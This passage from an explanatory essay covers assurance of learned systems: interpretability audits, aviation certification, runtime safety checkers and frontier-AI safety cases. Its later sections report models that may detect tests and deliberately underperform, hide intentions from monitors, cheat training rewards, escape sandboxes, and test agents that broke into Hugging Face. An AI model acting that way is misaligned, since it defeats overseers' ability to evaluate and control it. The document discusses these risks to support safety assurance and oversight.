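The network combines all six with XOR. B and C cancel, as do D and E, so the output is always x₂. Component A alone is a circuit that matches the network on every input. B and D together form another, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. One researcher might report that the network copies its second input, and another that it compares the inputs and then undoes the comparison, and no test of the outputs could show which is right.

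The example also shows why small circuits are hard to find. A, B and C together match the network, and removing any one of them breaks the match, so a method that removes one component at a time would keep all three. Yet A alone also matches the network, so B and C could be removed together. To be sure of finding the smallest circuit, one might have to try every combination of components.

Weaker goals take fewer checks. Going through 1,000 components once takes 1,000 checks, and repeating this until no single component can be removed can take up to a million. Hadad and colleagues describe a method by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) that needs only about ten checks, because each check halves the search. That method guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one component that can't be removed, so the rest could be unnecessary.

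Hadad and colleagues found that a stricter test of a circuit can make the search easier. They require the circuit to match the network whatever values the removed components take, within the range they can produce. Under certain conditions, adding components to a circuit that passes can't break it, because the test already covered the values they take. Trying to remove each component once then gives a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without failing the test. The smallest circuit remains hard to find in general, but modern solvers often find it, or a close approximation, for small networks.

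For language models, the guarantees are still much narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* examines attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to an earlier copy of the current word. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head did this in all 60 and the other in 36. The paper then tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same token if the numbers representing the words changed slightly. For the smallest change tested, the proof succeeded in every sentence for the first head and in only one for the second.

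A failed proof is a reason not to assume that two heads with the same label are equally dependable, though it doesn't show that the second head's attention would shift. When the allowed change was four times as large, the proofs failed for the first head too. By the paper's estimate, even that change was about 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so none of these proofs covers replacing a single word.

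### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Supporters of this research can point out that a partial explanation is enough to find a fault. If suppressing a group of features in the original model removes a bad behaviour, those features matter, even if we understand little of the rest of the model. The graphs can also lead researchers to hypotheses they would not otherwise have thought to test. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of their findings surprised them, and that a trained person can often spot the main mechanism in ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. Once researchers have a specific hypothesis, they may be able to check it with a simpler tool such as a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers to predict whether some property is present.

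Using the method to show that a model is safe is much harder. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the method would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 7.7%

If a method revealed 95% of dangerous mechanisms and found none, the probability that the model is dangerous would fall to about 0.6%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, which is not the same as the share of prompts that give satisfying insight. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finding no problem would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because their method could easily have missed a problem.

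Covering many prompts would also take a long time. At two hours per graph, one person could study about 1,000 graphs in a working year. If a quarter of them were satisfying and none of those showed a fault, then by the rule of three, the share of similar prompts with a visible fault could still be as high as about 1.2%. A mechanism active across many prompts, like the bias feature in the planted-fault model, is a more promising target because an auditor could notice it after studying just a few conversations.

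A more accurate replacement network would help, but researchers would still miss the dangerous behaviour if it had no feature for it. Ladner and Althoff suggest that if the error stays large despite training, the replacement probably has too few features, and researchers can add more. Weight-sparse transformers don't need a replacement, but so far this has worked only in models much smaller than the ones people use.

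## What evidence do engineers and regulators accept?

Interpretability methods can't yet rule out faults in a large model, and formal proofs cover only narrow properties. People who approve systems with learned components therefore rely mainly on data, test results and development records. Aviation regulators have described in detail what this evidence should contain, but their rules are still drafts. Engineers can also limit the harm a model can do, so they need to prove less about it. Developers of large language models mostly offer test results and have only begun to write the structured safety arguments that other industries use.

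### Why tracing code to requirements stops working

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers break a system's requirements down into software requirements, break those into more detailed ones, and then write code to meet them. They record the links in both directions, so a reviewer can start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a line of code and find the requirement it serves. A line with no requirement is suspicious because it might do something nobody asked for. For the most critical software, the tests must also exercise every decision in the code.

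This discipline partly replaces tests that would take too long. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than about once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take three billion hours without a failure, so DO-178C requires a strict process rather than a measurement of the software's failure rate.

The same process works for the code that runs a neural network, which is mostly loops that multiply and add, but it reveals almost nothing about the parameters. In the nine-parameter edge detector, one test with the input (0.9, 0.2) runs every line of code and both branches of the ReLU function, because one hidden unit is on and the other is off. The test would still cover all the code if the final constant were −100 instead of −1, although that network would never report an edge. A reviewer also cannot trace a parameter to one requirement,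 because each parameter may affect many outputs.

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, acknowledges in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise describes standards such as DO-178 as insufficient, because data now drive development instead of requirements.

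### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's answer is to examine the data and the training process more closely, an approach it called learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) quoted an early version, in which EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on a sample would also perform adequately on new data in operation. EASA developed the idea in a series of concept papers and published the second issue in March 2024.

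Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that finds the runway and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the centre line. The steps in this made-up example follow EASA's approach.

The company first describes what the system is for, who uses it and when. It then defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned component has to work. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) treats these definitions as central to learning assurance. For the runway system, the domain might include paved runways 20 to 60 metres wide, by day or night, in rain but not snow, from three kilometres away. EASA also asks the company to state what the system should not be used for.

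The company sets data requirements, which specify what the data must contain and how good they must be. For example, it might require the marked runway edges to be accurate to within two pixels and every image to have a record of its origin.

**One form of evidence is that the data are complete and representative.** Data are complete if they cover the whole domain well enough, and representative if they contain each condition about as often as it occurs in use. These goals can conflict. If one approach in 500 is to a wet runway at night, a representative set with one image from each of 10,000 approaches has only about 20 such images. Hoeffding's margin for that group is 30 percentage points. Adding 2,000 more of these images reduces the margin to 3 points, but they then make up a sixth of the set.

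The company can correct for this by weighting the results. If the system makes errors on 12% of approaches on wet nights and 2% of other approaches, its raw error rate on the enlarged set is 3.7%, while the rate to expect in use is 2.02%. The company should also report the 12%, because the 2.02% average doesn't show how much worse the system performs on wet nights.

When engineers train the model, they record the design, the settings and the reasons for their choices. They set the required performance before they see the final results.

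Engineers verify the trained model on images that played no part in its development, including some taken in difficult conditions and some slightly altered. They then test it again on the aircraft's own computer, because converting a model to run on different hardware can change its outputs.

After approval, the company monitors the system in use for falling performance, changes in the inputs and unexpected behaviour. If an airport installs a new kind of runway light, for instance, the original test results may no longer apply there.

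Even after these steps, the company's list of conditions may omit something that matters, and a test on 10,000 approaches can't show a failure rate as low as one in a billion. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system, and it expects early uses to be modest. A pilot who can see the runway can ignore a wrong display if there is time to notice the error. EASA warns that just putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough.

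### Rules that are still drafts

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, a set of general specifications that it hopes will eventually work across different areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to each area. EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work doesn't mention the second proposal.

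EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment from June to August. It adds two harder cases, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. A concept paper is guidance, so a company that follows it still needs approval under the existing rules.

Companies also need an agreed standard for the engineering work. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee was then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026),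 from June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development. An earlier EUROCAE work plan set a target date of June 2027 for the committee's report on reinforcement learning.

Even a finished standard will need agreed methods for meeting it. EASA managed a two-year research project with Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA says the project aimed to identify concrete ways for companies to comply with learning assurance. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

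### Cars, medical devices and the AI Act

Regulators and standards bodies in other fields ask for similar evidence. For cars, ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends both to AI. Manufacturers set safety requirements for the learned component, derive data requirements from them, test the result and explain in a written argument why the evidence is sufficient. They also monitor the system after release. Borg and colleagues' argument for SMIRK includes 34 pieces of evidence, even though SMIRK is a research system.

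In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of medical devices to describe their development and test data, keep the two independent, and report performance for relevant groups of patients. Updates are a problem because retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere. To deal with this, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a plan that states which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

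The EU's AI Act covers many industries. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions. Neither article sets a minimum score, so the technical standards supporting the Act will largely determine what counts as "appropriate".

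These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one for AI in products that already need safety approval. Aircraft and cars fall under their own laws, which have to take the Act's requirements into account. EASA's proposed specifications are an attempt to do this for aviation.

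### Limiting what the model can cause

According to EASA's paper, an AI tool that a company uses in its work may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on that output without checking it. Engineers can apply the same idea inside a machine through runtime assurance, which means adding a small component that checks the model's proposed actions and takes over when necessary. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, has published a report on AI with separate chapters on tolerating failures and on automated supervision.

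Imagine a driverless vehicle in a fenced yard. Every tenth of a second, a large neural network chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. A laser measures the distance d to the nearest obstacle in the vehicle's path. The vehicle can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². Before each step, a short program assumes that the network will choose full acceleration, and checks whether the vehicle could still stop afterwards. If its speed is v and the step lasts t seconds, the condition is

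d > vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b)

where a is the maximum acceleration and b is the braking rate. The first two terms are the distance the vehicle covers during the step, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 10 metres a second, the sum is 1 + 0.01 + 10.4, or about 11.4 metres. If the obstacle is closer than that, the program ignores the network and brakes.

We can prove that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle if it starts with enough room to stop. If the condition holds at one check, the vehicle will still have room to stop at the next, whatever the network does in between. If the condition then fails, the program brakes at once and the vehicle stops in time. The proof doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it holds whether there are nine or a trillion of them.

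It does depend on several facts about the world:

- The laser has to detect the obstacle and measure its distance correctly. If it reads two metres too far, the vehicle may hit the obstacle unless the program allows for the error.
- The brakes have to work as expected. On ice, where the vehicle might brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 27 metres instead of 11.4.
- The obstacle has to stay still. Stopping takes about 2.1 seconds, in which a person running towards the vehicle at 3 metres a second covers 6.4 metres.
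- Stopping has to be safe, as it usually is in a yard but not on a railway crossing. An aircraft can't stop at all, so it needs another fallback.
- The program must be able to override the network even if the network's computer fails.

Engineers can measure all of these, which is much easier than understanding the network. The testing is also more manageable. Suppose the network outputs a dangerous action less than once in 1,000 hours, and the checker fails to stop it less than once in 100,000 such cases. If the two failures are unrelated, an accident happens less than once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, establishing the first rate takes 3,000 hours without a dangerous action, and establishing the second takes 300,000 simulated cases without a checker failure. Testing the whole system directly would take 300 million hours. Each of the two results has 95% confidence, so together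 they have at least 90%. But if fog causes errors in the network and also blocks the laser, the failures are related and the calculation is wrong.

This approach suits models that control something, because engineers can often state the safe limits in terms of speed and distance. It helps less with recognition, because a program checking whether SMIRK had missed a pedestrian would have to recognise pedestrians itself. The yard vehicle avoids this problem by stopping for any obstacle, including a traffic cone, which is acceptable at low speed in a yard but dangerous on a busy road. The limits are even harder to state for text. A checker can prevent a language model from deleting files or using the internet, but no short formula separates harmful advice from good advice.

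### What developers of language models offer

Developers of the most capable language models mainly offer tests of dangerous abilities as evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies plan tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, and set conditions under which they would halt development or deployment. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then put sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development.

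If a model can't do something dangerous even with expert help, it needs no safeguard against doing it. But a model may fail a test because the testers used poor prompts, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI's framework lists deliberate underperformance as a subject for research. Once a model has a dangerous ability, capability tests no longer support a claim of safety, and the developer needs evidence that the safeguards work or that the model won't misuse the ability.

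Evidence from pre-deployment tests can be incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The existing tests had missed this behavior, so OpenAI sensibly paused access and built new tests from the failures.

A safety case puts the evidence into an explicit argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

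A simple hypothetical safety case might claim that a model can't attack outside computers during training. One supporting claim is that the network blocks every connection to the internet, and the evidence is that a team tried to get out and failed. Another is that a monitor would detect an attempt and stop the run, and the evidence is that it caught 980 of 1,000 staged attempts. A critic can then point out that the staged attempts are only the ones people thought of, and that a fault in the computer system both protections share might disable them at once. Without the written argument, a reader would see only a 98% detection rate and might not ask what claim it supports.

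In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This shifts the focus from whether a model is safe to release to whether it is safe to train, which makes sense if a model can cause harm before release.

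The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's main recommendations. Developers should clean up training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, and penalise models that try to exploit the test environment. They should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set levels at which a run can't continue. Automatic graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, since rewarding or punishing that reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. OpenAI also suggests using partly trained models to look for ways to escape the isolated test environment, keeping records that nobody can alter, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects serious misbehaviour.

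These guidelines cover training, not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure that the proposal would be enough, but thought that carrying it out fully would be far better than current practice. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

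The proposal improves on a list of test scores because it requires the developer to state what each test is supposed to prove, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence. Aviation also has a regulator outside the company that decides whether the argument is good enough, whereas these guidelines are OpenAI's own.

### Is tested reliability enough without understanding?

People use all of these approaches without fully understanding the model. The philosopher Alex John London defends doing so in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before researchers explained how it works in 1971, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better. London also argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation can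 be a worse guide than a careful test. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to save lives, but in a large trial, patients on the drugs died more often.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek make a more general argument, called computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). It builds on the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the person can explain the process. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. For computer simulations, they look for evidence of reliability in checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the record of similar methods, and expert judgement. Durán and Karin Jongsma apply this argument to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They add that a reliable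 result doesn't settle what a doctor should do, since that also depends on what the patient wants.

One objection is that comparing AI systems with drugs makes many of them seem better tested than they are. A drug trial gives the treatment to some patients and not to others, then compares what happens to them. Many medical models have only been tested on stored records. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was accurate on such records, but would have harmed patients if doctors had used it to decide on treatment. So a good AUC isn't equivalent to a successful trial. This objection applies more to people who cite London too loosely than to London himself, who wants evidence that a system works for the specific task.

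A deeper problem is deciding which process needs to be reliable. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), point out that any belief results from many processes, some described broadly and others narrowly, and each can have a different success rate. For example, the chest X-ray network in Zech and colleagues' study scored much better on the two hospitals' combined images than on either hospital's alone. A doctor at one of those hospitals should use that hospital's figure, but somebody had to suspect what the network was relying on before they could see that the hospital mattered. Even a partial understanding of a model can therefore help people decide which reliability figure to use.

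Understanding also helps when conditions change. If engineers know why a bridge stands, they can work out how a heavier lorry will affect it. With a black box, they have to test again. Defenders of tested reliability can reply that explanations don't always reveal problems either. Doctors linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children, only around 1980. By then, people had used the drug for more than 70 years without knowing how it relieves pain, and for almost another decade after researchers found out.

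London's argument seems convincing when a good trial supports a fixed model with a narrow task and failures common enough to show up in testing, at least if no simpler model does as well (Rudin's point). It's much weaker for a general-purpose language model, whose developers keep updating it and whose users keep finding new tasks for it. The worst failures may also be too rare to appear in any trial. And unlike a tablet, whose chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial, a language model may detect that it's being tested and behave differently.
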